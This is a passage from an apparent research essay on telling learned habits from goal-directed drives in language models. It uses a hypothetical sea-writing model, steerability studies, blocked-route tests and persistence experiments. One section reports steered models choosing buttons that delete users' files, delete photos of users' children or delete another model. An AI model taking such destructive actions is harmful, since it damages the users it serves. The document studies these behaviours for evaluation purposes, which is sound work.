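For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for a total of twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used a form of preference training on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from a learned reward on Llama-3.1. They then told each model to follow one pole "without exception", even against its own preference, and repeated the test with the other pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that always chose the trained side would score zero.

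Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88 percent of the test questions. This fell to 27 percent after 48 training updates, about 3 percent of the run, and to 0.9 percent by the end, when the model also chose the trained side on essentially every question that left the perspective open. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had excluded from training. On those questions, the model chose the trained side by default 99 percent of the time and followed both instructions about 1 percent of the time. These results don't settle whether a default that carries over to new subjects is a drive.

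In the preference-trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, the default had already collapsed almost completely at the weakest training pressure, but steerability stayed above 80 percent. At the strongest pressure, steerability fell below 25 percent. So a theme that appears whenever a user leaves the subject open can be easy or very hard to dislodge, depending on how strongly developers trained the model.

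The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. Another model rated Llama's answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expressed the requested view and 4 was neutral. When instructions opposed the training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The lowest average Dierking and colleagues report during training was 4.89, still on the requested side of neutral. At that point, the model was choosing the trained option on more than 99 percent of multiple-choice questions, whatever the instruction. An observer who used only multiple-choice questions would have judged the model almost impossible to steer, even though it could still argue for the other side in its own words.

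### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues describe two ways in which steering can fail. In a "can't" failure, the model can't identify which response matches the requested perspective. In a "won't" failure, it can, but gives the other response anyway. To distinguish the two failures, they gave the model a description of one pole and asked which of two responses fit it better, adding that the question was not about the model's own preference. They did the same for the other pole, and the model had to answer both questions correctly.

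Recognition fell along with steerability, and most of the questions on which steering failed were "can't" failures. Dierking and colleagues then took the fully trained Llama models and trained them further on recognition questions alone, with no examples of following an instruction to take a side:

| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | At the start | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
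|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

Recognition training restored steerability and left most of the default in place, so a developer might be able to make a model easier to steer without changing what it does when nobody asks for anything different. The default did weaken in some runs, falling to 35 percent in the one trained toward tradition and the near term.

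The recognition and steering questions had similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice on a closely related task. Each configuration also had only one run. Some of the trained models gave little probability to either answer letter, which makes comparing the letters less reliable, but the collapse and the recovery both appeared in the runs without this problem.

"Can't" may also be too strong. The recognition test is a multiple-choice question, and a model with a habit of choosing the trained option in any such question would fail it even if it could otherwise identify the response that fit. The written answers and the recovery of recognition after a small number of updates both suggest that much of the knowledge survived. A second experiment, with political survey questions, gives another reason for doubt. Before any of this training, the model followed both instructions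 on 46 percent of the questions but passed the recognition test on only 13 percent, so on at least 33 percent it gave the answers it had failed to recognize.

An observer could show the sea model a desert story and a sea story by other writers and ask which is which, then ask what a desert story usually contains. It would almost certainly answer both correctly. If it still wrote about a lighthouse when asked for a desert story, Dierking and colleagues would call this a "won't" failure. That name suggests a refusal, but a habit can produce the same result, as when someone who has just moved knows the new address and still drives to the old house after work.

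### The four possible results

Combining the instruction with the recognition test gives four possible results:

| | Recognizes the alternative | Fails to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | A habit that instructions can override, or a drive that gives way to them | The same two possibilities, with a recognition test that is probably faulty |
| Doesn't comply | A habit too strong for the instruction, or a drive that outranks it | A lost ability, or a habit that also spoils the recognition test; a drive remains possible |

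A model that readily writes a good desert story when asked could still have a drive to write about the sea. McDougall's patriot similarly did his job abroad faithfully while he saved up to go home. Developers train models heavily to do what users ask, so compliance shows only that any such drive is weaker than the model's tendency to follow instructions.

Some invented probabilities show how much each result might matter:

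| Result | If there is a drive | If there is a fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 80% | 90% |
| Recognizes the alternative but doesn't comply | 15% | 5% |
| Neither recognizes it nor complies | 5% | 5% |

After the forty sea pieces, the probability of a drive was 22 percent. If the model complies with the instruction, that probability falls to about 20 percent. If the model neither complies nor recognizes the alternative, the probability stays at 22 percent. If the model recognizes the alternative but doesn't comply, the probability rises to about 46 percent. This last result is the most informative, but it would occur only about 7 percent of the time, and even then a fixed default would remain slightly more probable than a drive.

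The test is still worth running for practical reasons. The editor who wants a varied story collection mainly needs to know whether the model will write about deserts when asked. A failure is also a reason not to read too much into other tests, because a model that can't produce the alternative when plainly asked may not be able to produce it for any other purpose.

### Lifting the instruction

If the model complies, the observer can withdraw the instruction and see whether the sea comes back. For example, the observer might ask for five desert stories in a row and then say that the sixth can be about anything. This has to happen within one conversation, because in a new conversation without notes from the old one, the theme should return at its usual rate whether it comes from a habit or a drive.

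If the sea is a fixed default, the sixth story depends on the model's usual tendency and on the five desert stories, which are still in the text and make another desert more likely. The sea should therefore appear less often than usual at first, recover over the next few stories, and return in a familiar form, such as the lighthouse keeper. A drive could bring the sea back sooner, and in a form that builds on the desert setting. For example, a geologist might find shells in the sand, and the story might follow her to the ancient coastline.

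One shell story would prove little, because a model with a strong sea habit could also continue that way. The observer would need to count, across many conversations, how often the return to the sea built on the earlier stories. It would also help to give the same five desert stories to a model with no sea theme and ask it for a sixth. If that model writes about shells just as often, the desert stories are probably responsible.

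The desert setting may affect the result. After five desert stories, a prompt to write about "anything" can sound like a request for a contrast, and the sea is an obvious one. The observer should repeat the test, once with five city stories and once with five forest stories. If the sea appears more often than usual only after the desert stories, contrast is the likelier explanation. If it appears more often after all three settings, something may have built up while the instruction was in force, but the dust-bathing chickens showed that an urge to perform a rigid movement can build up too.

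Some observers will want to forbid the sea outright, perhaps to see whether the model looks for loopholes. They should also forbid railways, using the same wording in a separate set of conversations, and count how often railways turn up after they lift the ban. The sea model has no known tendency to write about railways, so any increase shows the effect of naming the forbidden subject. Suppose railways rise from 1 percent of stories to 6 percent, while the sea rises from its usual 90 percent to 93 percent. The railway ban multiplied the odds of railways by about six, and the sea ban multiplied the odds of the sea by only about one and a half, so the sea's increase would need no further explanation.

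## Blocking the usual route

When an editor asks the sea model for a desert story, the result depends partly on how strongly training has taught the model to obey. In a blocked-route test, the observer gives no instructions but stops the model's usual means from working, then checks whether the model reaches the same end another way. James asked a similar question about what Romeo does when someone builds a wall in front of him.

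### Designing the test

The observer starts by naming the suspected goal without mentioning the usual behavior. "The model wants to write evening pieces about the sea" is too narrow, because only an evening piece about the sea could achieve that goal. "The model wants to express itself" is too loose, because any action would count. "The model wants readers to think about the sea" is testable, since a poem, a photograph or a trip to an aquarium could each achieve it. The observer should write down the goal and the actions that would achieve it before the first run. Otherwise almost anything the model does after the block can look like another way to reach the goal.

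The next step is to block the model's usual route to the theme, but an instruction is a poor way to do it. In an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model told to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" often answers "Paris" anyway. An instruction can also hide a drive, because an obedient model will treat it as a ban on reaching the sea by any route. The company could instead let the sea model write on any subject and have the publishing software reject pieces about the sea. The model can then try other routes to the sea without breaking a rule.

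The model must be able to detect the rejection. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test in which software blocks some of an agent's tools, silent failures did the most harm because agents were less likely to recognize that their current path no longer worked. A short notice after each rejected piece avoids this problem, but mentioning the sea in the notice could make the model more likely to write about it next. The runs without a block therefore need a notice that mentions the sea too. For example, the notice could read "Subject: the sea. Published" in those runs and "Subject: the sea. Not published" in the blocked runs.

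At least two other routes to the goal must stay open, and one of them should look nothing like the blocked one. For example, the readers' website might also have a newsletter that takes one-line tips and a front page that displays one shelf from an online library. A tip about a beach would resemble the usual behavior because it is a small piece of writing about the sea, but choosing shelf 7 because the catalogue lists it as the sea shelf would look nothing like it.

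These routes should be short and easy to see. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions with no function in common. The software disabled the first suitable function an agent called and returned a message saying that it was unavailable and advising the agent to try another. Accuracy fell from 71.4 to 41.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5 to 38.4 percent for GPT-4o. All five models in the main experiment lost 36 to 45 percent of their accuracy. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but two of the models still lost about a third of their accuracy when the prompts included clarifying hints.

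In more than half of the failures, the agent's searches never found the right function. When one of the models, Qwen 2.5, had only three functions to choose from, blocking the usual route hardly affected its performance. These models are old, but the same problem could affect a test of any model, since an agent can't take another route if it hasn't found one. Accuracy in *PlanBench-XL* also dropped sharply when only the longest route was left.

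Before the main test, the observer should confirm that the model can use the other routes when told to. In separate conversations, the observer tells the sea model to bring the sea to readers through the newsletter, and then through the library shelf.

Finally, the observer scores whether the model reached the goal, regardless of its stated plans. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes a log from an agent stuck at a barrier in a simple simulated world. The agent wrote that it needed to find a different direction, moved forward into the barrier, then did both again. An observer who read only those plans would have recorded a series of attempted detours.

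*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a useful scoring scheme for what agents do when a tool breaks:

| Category | What the agent does | What the sea model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Switches to the designated substitute | Displays the sea shelf |
| Alter | Uses another tool for a different action | Publishes a desert story |
| Retry | Tries the broken tool again | Submits another lighthouse diary |
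| Refuse | Declines to act | Ends the session |
| Other | Anything else | Anything else |

Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in more than 77 percent of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45 percent. GPT-4o often did something else, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken tool. A desert story and a second lighthouse diary both fail to bring readers the sea, but they are worth recording separately because only the diary shows the theme persisting.

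### Two control models

If the sea model ignores the other routes, the observer needs to check whether a model pursuing the goal would have used them. The observer should run the same test on an ordinary model with no sea theme, prompted to get readers thinking about the sea by any available means. If the prompted model also keeps submitting rejected poems, the setup is too difficult or the notice is unclear.

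This check is worth repeating with another goal, such as getting readers to think about mountains, because an instructed model that displays the sea shelf whatever its prompt asks for would be no use as a control. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) examined robot-control models that work from camera images and written instructions, and that had seemed to cope well with rewording. When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero. The models still tended to go for the original object, which showed that they had coped with rewording by ignoring the instructions.

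If the sea model does use the other routes, the observer needs to compare it with a model trained only to repeat the theme. The company can make one by fine-tuning the same ordinary model on free-time sessions that contain sea pieces, until it writes about the sea as often as the sea model does. In these examples, the pieces have no effect on anyone, and nothing shows another way to have an effect. If this repeating model also turns to the sea shelf after a rejection, the theme has probably just spread to a new setting, as OpenAI's goblins did. Fine-tuning could conceivably produce a drive by accident, but that would be a strange result of training only for repetition.

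### Resemblance and function

A model can replace a blocked output with something similar simply because of how it chooses words. Suppose it would continue a sentence with "sea" 60 percent of the time, "ocean" 24 percent, "forest" 10 percent and "kitchen" 6 percent. If software removes "sea" and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100 percent, "ocean" rises to 24/40, or 60 percent, without any goal entering the calculation.

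Substitution by resemblance, in which the new output is similar to the old one, suggests a wide habit, meaning a fixed default that covers a whole family of related outputs. In substitution by function, the new action brings about the same outcome, however different it looks. For example, a model that stops writing poems and displays shelf 7 has produced a single digit, which resembles a lighthouse diary only in its effect on readers.

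The two kinds of substitution often overlap. If the filter looks only for the word "sea", a poem about the ocean both resembles the rejected one and gets the subject to readers, so it does little to show which explanation is right. A piece about a lake resembles the usual ones but doesn't reliably make readers think of the sea, so a wide habit explains it better than a drive does. The sea shelf is the most informative substitute because a habit of writing about the sea is unlikely to make the model choose it more often after a rejection.

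A similar substitute isn't evidence against a drive, because trying the closest alternative first is a sensible way to pursue a goal. A tea drinker whose café has run out tries the one next door before doing anything more inventive. To get more information, the observer can make the similar route less effective than the dissimilar one and tell the model so. For example, the observer could state in the notice that newsletter tips reach 200 readers and the front-page shelf reaches 600.

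These are the predictions once the software starts rejecting sea pieces:

| What the observer counts | Narrow habit | Wide habit | Drive to get readers thinking about the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening pieces | As many about the sea as before | Some shift to lakes and rivers | Fewer about the sea |
| Newsletter tips about the sea | No increase | Possibly an increase | Some increase |
| Choices of the sea shelf | No increase | Little or no increase | The largest increase |
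| Use of the sea shelf when told to | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row is the same under every hypothesis, which is why the check of ability can't replace the test itself.

### Forbidding GPT-5.2 its usual activity

One run in the February 2026 study of models in conversation with themselves comes close to a blocked-route test. Two copies of GPT-5.2 usually designed procedures together, so the researchers gave both of them nine prohibitions to prevent it. They could not, for example, design frameworks or systems, number successive versions, write code or create structured products such as decision trees. The prompt told them to talk like a person would, and the opening message said they could discuss whatever they wanted.

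The conversation began with feeling busy but not satisfied. One copy remarked that full days can feel oddly similar. By turn 22, the copies had built a branching decision system. A hypothetical person would pick one word for what was bothering them and another for their kind of work, and the system would return a single ten-minute task. The last message gave rules for writing a rough paragraph, including what the second sentence had to contain and when to stop.

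It is reasonable to argue that the copies were pursuing a goal by another route, if the goal was to produce a procedure that someone could follow. The prompt ruled out the usual means, and the copies reached much the same result in conversational language, without code or version numbers. They also started from a subject that didn't obviously call for a procedure. If a person promised to stop organizing everyone's lives and then found another way to do it, observers would conclude that the person still wanted to.

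The case for a wide habit is stronger, though. The prompt had specifically forbidden decision trees, and a branching decision system is very nearly a decision tree, which suggests that the block failed. The prohibitions may even have helped the behavior return, since the prompt listed the forbidden activities by name, and Mann and colleagues found that naming a forbidden word usually makes it more likely to appear. Post-training also gives models much practice at asking for a few details and offering a tailored plan. A model with that habit will turn most conversations about dissatisfaction into advice.

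The researchers then kept the prohibitions and told the copies to talk about climbing. This time the conversation stayed on climbing and became very technical. The copies analyzed chains of failure, such as how a slipping foot overloads a hand, which leaves no time to correct the foot. Three runs gave similar results. The researchers saw this as the same precision about causes that GPT-5.2 normally shows when it designs procedures.

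An analysis of a slipping foot isn't a procedure for anyone to follow. If the model had a drive to produce such procedures, and climbing was another outlet for it, the climbing conversations mostly didn't reach that goal. Someone could redefine the goal as careful causal analysis, but they would be changing it after seeing the result. The two conversations shared a manner of talking, as we would expect from a broad habit. Ko and Geiping likewise found that each model drifted toward its own style across 20 debate topics. Experienced climbers also talk this way about falling, so someone should give the same prompt to other models before attributing the style to GPT-5.2.

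The setup may contribute to the pattern. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that when a model's output is fed back as its input, the experimenter decides whether the new text replaces the old text, is added to it or is included as a summary. The loop's behavior depends on this rule as well as on the model. If two copies of GPT-5.2 are talking and each can see the whole conversation, one early menu of options gives both an example to imitate for the rest of it.

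A further run could separate the two readings. The researchers would drop the prohibitions and have software strip any procedure or menu out of a message before the other copy receives it, and add a notice saying so. Each copy would also have one command that passes the subject to a human consultant, who would write a procedure and send it to people who could use it, and another that passes the subject to an illustrator. If the model is trying to get procedures to people, it should call the consultant more often when the software strips out its own procedures, but not call the illustrator similarly more often. If it has a broad habit, it should keep writing menus in new words and not call the consultant. Fifty conversations with the stripping and fifty without would be enough to detect a large difference. In half of each set, the copies should see only the latest message, to measure how much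 the accumulated text matters.

### Experiments in which the prompt supplied the goal

Researchers have tested in several more controlled settings how well models get around obstacles. In the three experiments described here, the prompt gave the model its goal. The experiments therefore show whether a model can find another way to reach a goal it was given, but they can't show that a recurring theme comes from a goal of the model's own.

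In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes drawn in text. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the key was elsewhere. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and nearly 99 percent of its steps were optimal.

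When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. The model rarely took wasteful steps, but 75 percent of those it took led toward the key. Aimless steps would probably lead that way about half the time. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of these runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of them, compared with 75.5 percent in matching mazes without a key, but that difference could easily be chance.

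So the same model could pursue a goal competently and still be drawn to an object that didn't help. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the pull comes from the association of keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and told the model to fetch the key first if a door stood in the way. The successful detour is also less impressive because the model was following these instructions. Similarly, the sea model might be pursuing a real goal while the sea keeps turning up for unrelated reasons.

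The maze study also shows how a model can miss a route while still aiming at its goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58 percent of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. When fog hid most of the maze, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking moved toward dead ends it had already seen.

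In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) examined what happens when a familiar method stops working without warning. The test adapts a psychological task in which people sort cards by a rule that changes partway through. Agents scheduled meetings for 90 turns, using three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65, but in some runs it stayed the same for comparison.

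The table shows the results when the tools that worked came from a group that had never worked before. It also gives an accuracy score for the whole test, calculated by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. Ye ran the test once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told agents to keep using whatever had just worked and switch groups as soon as it failed.

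| Model | Turns that missed the working group | Turns that finished the task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 99% | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 39% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with one or two others. The extra calls lowered its accuracy, but it still finished most of the meetings. DeepSeek was more accurate but finished fewer. Ranking the two models by how neatly they switched would put them in the wrong order for this purpose.

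On at least 96 percent of the turns when agents missed the working group, they favored a group that had worked earlier. Some of this is probably the persistence of old habits, but the design exaggerates it, because whenever the new group was the right answer, the only two wrong answers were groups that had worked before. Going back to an old tool can also be sensible, since in some runs the old tools did start working again.

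The habit is easier to see in one of DeepSeek's runs, where the agent settled on one group at the start and kept calling it through two changes. At turn 41 it noted "All failed", took a time from a different tool, drafted the email and finished. For the rest of that stretch, only the names and the date changed. The greylag goose similarly keeps rolling after the egg has gone. But DeepSeek found the working group much more often with the prompt to switch, so this wasn't simply a lack of ability. MiMo and Gemini barely improved, so an inability to switch remains a possible explanation for them.

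Ye also tried replacing the bare failure signal with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though there were only a few runs. A clear rejection notice may therefore not be enough to make the sea model look for another route, even if it has a goal that the route would serve. The instructed control would reveal this problem.

The third experiment measured persistence after a setback. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to stack 15 simulated blocks into a tower, which collapsed partway up. The software reported strong winds as the cause and let the model stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 got to five blocks, judged that the tower might not be feasible and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower collapsed at 11 blocks, and the model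 wrote "I'm determined to complete this task" and rebuilt it to 15.

Gemini showed the persistence McDougall described when it rebuilt the tower, but not the variation, because it stacked the blocks the same way both times. A model with a strong habit of continuing whatever it has started would do the same. This would become a blocked-route test if the software stopped Gemini from stacking blocks but left another way to get the tower built, such as asking a second agent with a crane. Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that training may have given models other goals, such as finishing quickly.

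Their measure of goal-directedness is useful for a blocked-route test, because it takes ability into account:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The estimates of those abilities came from testing parts of each task separately. For the sea model, the instructed control can stand in for full use of its abilities and the repeating control for chance.

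### A protocol for the sea model

The company could run the whole test as follows. The numbers are invented, but the run counts and thresholds are realistic. The suspected goal is to get readers to think about the sea.

Each run is a new conversation with no notes from earlier ones. The model first writes an evening piece on any subject, and the software replies with the subject and whether it published the piece. It adds that the same rule will hold for the rest of the evening. The model then gets one more action. It can write a second evening piece, which will reach 1,000 readers if published. It can send a one-line newsletter tip, which will reach 200. Or it can enter a number to display one of ten library shelves on the front page, which will reach 600. A catalogue lists the subject of every shelf in an order that changes from run to run.

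A model with a drive to make readers think about the sea should write a second piece when the software accepts sea pieces and choose the sea shelf when it doesn't. Limiting the model to one action matters because with unlimited actions such a model might use every route from the start and have nothing to change after a rejection.

| Model | Sea pieces | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sea model | Published | 200 |
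| Sea model | Rejected | 200 |
| Repeating model | Published | 200 |
| Repeating model | Rejected | 200 |
| Instructed model | Published | 200 |
| Instructed model | Rejected | 200 |
| Sea model, told to display the sea shelf | Rejected | 50 |
| Sea model, told to display the mountain shelf | Rejected | 50 |

All runs use the temperature at which the company normally runs the model. The company draws no conclusion unless three conditions hold:

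- The sea model displays the correct shelf in at least 40 of the 50 runs for each of the two instructions.
- The instructed model chooses the sea shelf at least 30 percentage points more often when the software rejects sea pieces.
- The repeating model's share of first pieces about the sea is within 5 points of the sea model's.

The main result is how much the rejection increases choices of the sea shelf in the sea model, minus the same increase in the repeating model. Suppose these are the results:

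| Model | Sea shelf when published | Sea shelf when rejected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea model | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Repeating model | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Instructed model | 6% | 76% | 70 points |

The difference between the sea model and the repeating model is 24 points. The 95 percent margin of error, 1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p)/200) summed over the four shares in the first two rows, is about 9 points, so the true difference is probably between 15 and 33 points. On the measure adapted from Everitt and colleagues, the sea model scores (30 − 6)/(70 − 6), or about 0.38. It takes the detour far more often than the repeating model but much less often than a model with explicit orders.

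The company should fix its decision rule in advance. The sea model passes this stage if the whole range lies above 10 points and fails if the whole range lies below 10. If the range includes 10, the company adds 200 runs to each of the four groups once, recalculates, and treats a range that still includes 10 as inconclusive. The 10-point threshold allows for small differences between the sea model and the repeating model that are unrelated to an end. In the example, the sea model passes. If its choices of the sea shelf had risen only from 5 to 12 percent, the difference would have been 1 point with a margin of about 7, and it would have failed.

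More newsletter tips about the sea don't count as a pass, because a broad habit could produce them. The company should still report them, along with how many times the model followed a rejected sea piece with another one.

A model that passes is tested again with a second obstacle, because one detour might be a ready-made response, like a second reflex in James's headless frog. The company disables the shelf as well and offers a route the model hasn't seen before. The model can now choose by number which of six speakers, including a marine biologist, will address the readers. The company again checks that the model can use this route when told to and confirms that the instructed model finds it. It then runs the sea model and the repeating model 200 times each with and without the rejections, and applies the same 10-point rule.

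Suppose the chance of passing both stages is 50 percent if the sea theme comes from a drive and 2 percent if it comes from a fixed default. After the forty sea pieces, the probability of a drive was 22 percent. Passing both stages would raise it to about 88 percent, while failing would lower it only to about 13 percent.

Failing the test lowers the probability of a drive so little partly because the model might have a drive with a different goal from the one tested. If the drive is only for text about the sea to exist, the model has no reason to take a detour, since a rejected piece still exists. To test for that drive, the company would have to delete each sea piece as soon as the model finished it, tell the model about the deletion, and let it commission a piece from one of ten human writers, listed by number with their specialties.

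## Changing what the behavior costs and achieves

An observer can also leave the sea model free to publish on any subject, but change what a piece about the sea achieves or what drawbacks it has. Suppose again that the suspected goal is to get readers thinking about the sea. The observer can tell the model that nobody will read tonight's piece, whatever its subject, so a sea piece would not serve that goal. The observer can tell the model that readers have just finished a 30-part series about the sea, so the goal has already been met. Or the observer can add a drawback by having each sea piece take an editor away from answering readers' letters.

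In all three cases, the model should write fewer pieces about the sea if it has a drive to get readers thinking about the sea, and about as many as before if the theme is a fixed default.

Each change has its own complication. If the model learns that readers skip sea pieces but enjoy desert ones, it may switch to deserts merely because it takes this as a hint about what to write, so the notice should say that nobody will read the piece "whatever its subject". Mentioning a series about the sea can make the sea more likely to appear next, so the observer needs comparison runs that mention a series about railways. Some goals can also never be fully met, and a model that wants readers to think about the sea all day would find 30 episodes too few. Making the model give up more to write about the sea can reduce a habit as well as a drive, because a model trained to be helpful may drop the sea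 for the sake of the letters.

### Outcome devaluation

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to test whether a rat presses a lever to get food. They trained hungry rats to press for sugar pellets. Then they let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and gave them a drug that made them sick, so the rats no longer wanted the pellets. Psychologists call this step outcome devaluation. In the final test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that the pellets had become unpleasant. After moderate training, these rats pressed much less than rats that still liked the pellets, which suggests that they had been pressing to get them. But when Adams let rats earn 500 pellets instead of 100 before the devaluation, pressing became a habit, and they kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

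The sea theme could have a similar history. If the model keeps writing sea pieces that achieve nothing, the theme is probably a habit now, but an earlier version of the model may have written about the sea for a purpose.

A rat or a model can also fail this test for a reason other than habit. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss an experiment on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. When the experimenters told them that some of the rewards were now worthless, the patients more often kept responding for those rewards. They also knew less about which response earned which reward. One explanation is excess habit, in which a cue triggers the response too strongly. Another is weak goal control, in which the person has a poor record of what each response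 brings. Schulz and Scheuber derive what each explanation predicts for an AI agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome:

| | Weak goal control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores the devaluation | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of what each response earns | Poor | Intact |
| If researchers silence the link from cue to response | It still ignores the devaluation | It responds to the devaluation |

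The middle row is the easiest to check in the sea model. The observer can ask, in separate conversations, how many people will read tonight's piece and whether changing the subject would make a difference. If the model answers incorrectly, its continued sea pieces are weak evidence about whether it has a drive. The first row requires copies of the model from different points in training. The last requires researchers to find the link inside the network and switch it off without damaging whatever pursues goals, and Schulz and Scheuber note that the two may be impossible to separate.

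Long practice doesn't reliably produce habits either. Schulz and Scheuber report that another team tried five times to create habits in healthy people through overtraining and failed each time. So an observer can't assume a theme is a habit just because training rewarded it very often.

### Real and fake relief

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) tested whether language models will give something up for relief from a state that resembles pain. The design was adapted from research on animals. Animals in pain may prefer food that contains an effective painkiller.

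The experimenters first measured a model's internal activity while it read sentences about painful situations, and subtracted its activity on other sentences, such as frightening or neutral ones. They then added the difference, a list of numbers called a vector, to the model's activity while it ran, a technique called steering. This design is useful because the experimenters control the model's supposed goal, which is to get rid of the vector, and know exactly when the model has achieved it. The design works whether or not the vector hurts.

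The experiment used three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. After each user message, the model had to name one of two buttons. In most versions, one button was described as relieving the model's pain, often with a downside for someone, and the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. In one group of steered models, the relief button turned the steering vector off, and in a second group it did nothing. In both groups, the model's only feedback was the word "Done". A third group had random vectors of the same strength and a working button, and a fourth had no steering.

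These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model when the other button did nothing. The last two columns show how often a model with the pain vector pressed the relief button again after its first press:

| What the relief button also does | First choice, pain vector | First choice, random vector | First choice, no steering | Again after real relief | Again after fake relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
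| Nothing else | 56% | 81% | 86% | 99% | 98% |
| Makes the next answer worse | 25% | 19% | 1% | 57% | 88% |
| Deletes the user's files | 30% | 21% | 0% | 38% | 91% |
| Gives the user a painful zap | 52% | 34% | 2% | 58% | 97% |
| Deletes another model | 54% | 27% | under 1% | 49% | 94% |
| Deletes photos of the user's children | 55% | 15% | 0% | 24% | 94% |

The bottom row looks like strong evidence of a drive for relief. The steered model accepted a terrible consequence that the unsteered model never accepted, usually stopped once the relief had worked, and kept pressing when it hadn't.

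The rest of the table doesn't fit that reading well. When relief was free, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered model did. It also pressed the free button again just as often after real relief as after fake relief, even though real relief had left it with nothing to get rid of. When relief required a sacrifice, the model accepted a worse next answer 25 percent of the time and the loss of the photos 55 percent of the time. If it had been making these sacrifices to get relief, it should have accepted the loss of the photos less often than the worse answer.

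Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the promise of relief. When a button only deleted the photos, the steered model pressed it 75 percent of the time, more often than when the button also offered relief. The model was also more likely to press again after fake relief than after real relief, by 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 points with random vectors. So its second choice depended mainly on whether any steering was still on.

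In another check, the model was asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52 percent of these prompts, the steered model named the harmful button for both. Steering had apparently made that button's name a more likely answer to almost any question. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steered choices don't track relief, and an independent replication led to the same conclusion.

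The experiment's percentages may not hold for Qwen as released, because Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned the models first. Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model denied having feelings in all eight of its answers to test questions about its own state, and the largest model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. They therefore trained all three models on 1,684 examples to remove these denials, and afterward the 32-billion-parameter model gave none in eight answers. The comparisons between groups are still fair, because the examples left out the words "button" and "pain" and every group used the same fine-tuned models.

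The results also depended on the strength of the steering, so testing only one strength could have led to a very different conclusion. At half strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model, but at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button the prompt listed first.

The experiment is a good example to follow because it compares real relief, fake relief and random vectors. Without the random vectors, the difference between 24 and 94 percent would have been very persuasive. Likewise, if the sea model writes fewer sea pieces when nobody reads them, the observer still needs to know whether a model with no drive would do the same.

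### A reset tool

A related experiment had a more positive result. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered the open model OLMo-2-32B with a vector for bad feelings in general, built from passages about states such as dread and frustration. They told the model only that an "adjustment" was affecting its replies, let it observe the effects, and gave it a tool that would clear the adjustment from its next reply. The tool's description didn't mention pain or relief.

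The model used the tool on about 35 percent of turns with the vector at full strength and 21 percent at half strength. It used the tool on about 7 percent of turns with random vectors, and on 4 or 5 percent with the vector reversed, toward good feelings. Tool use therefore depended on both the kind of state and its strength, as we would expect if the model were trying to end a bad state. But when Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same procedure on the same model with their pain vector, it used the tool on only 2 to 5 percent of turns, less often than with random vectors.

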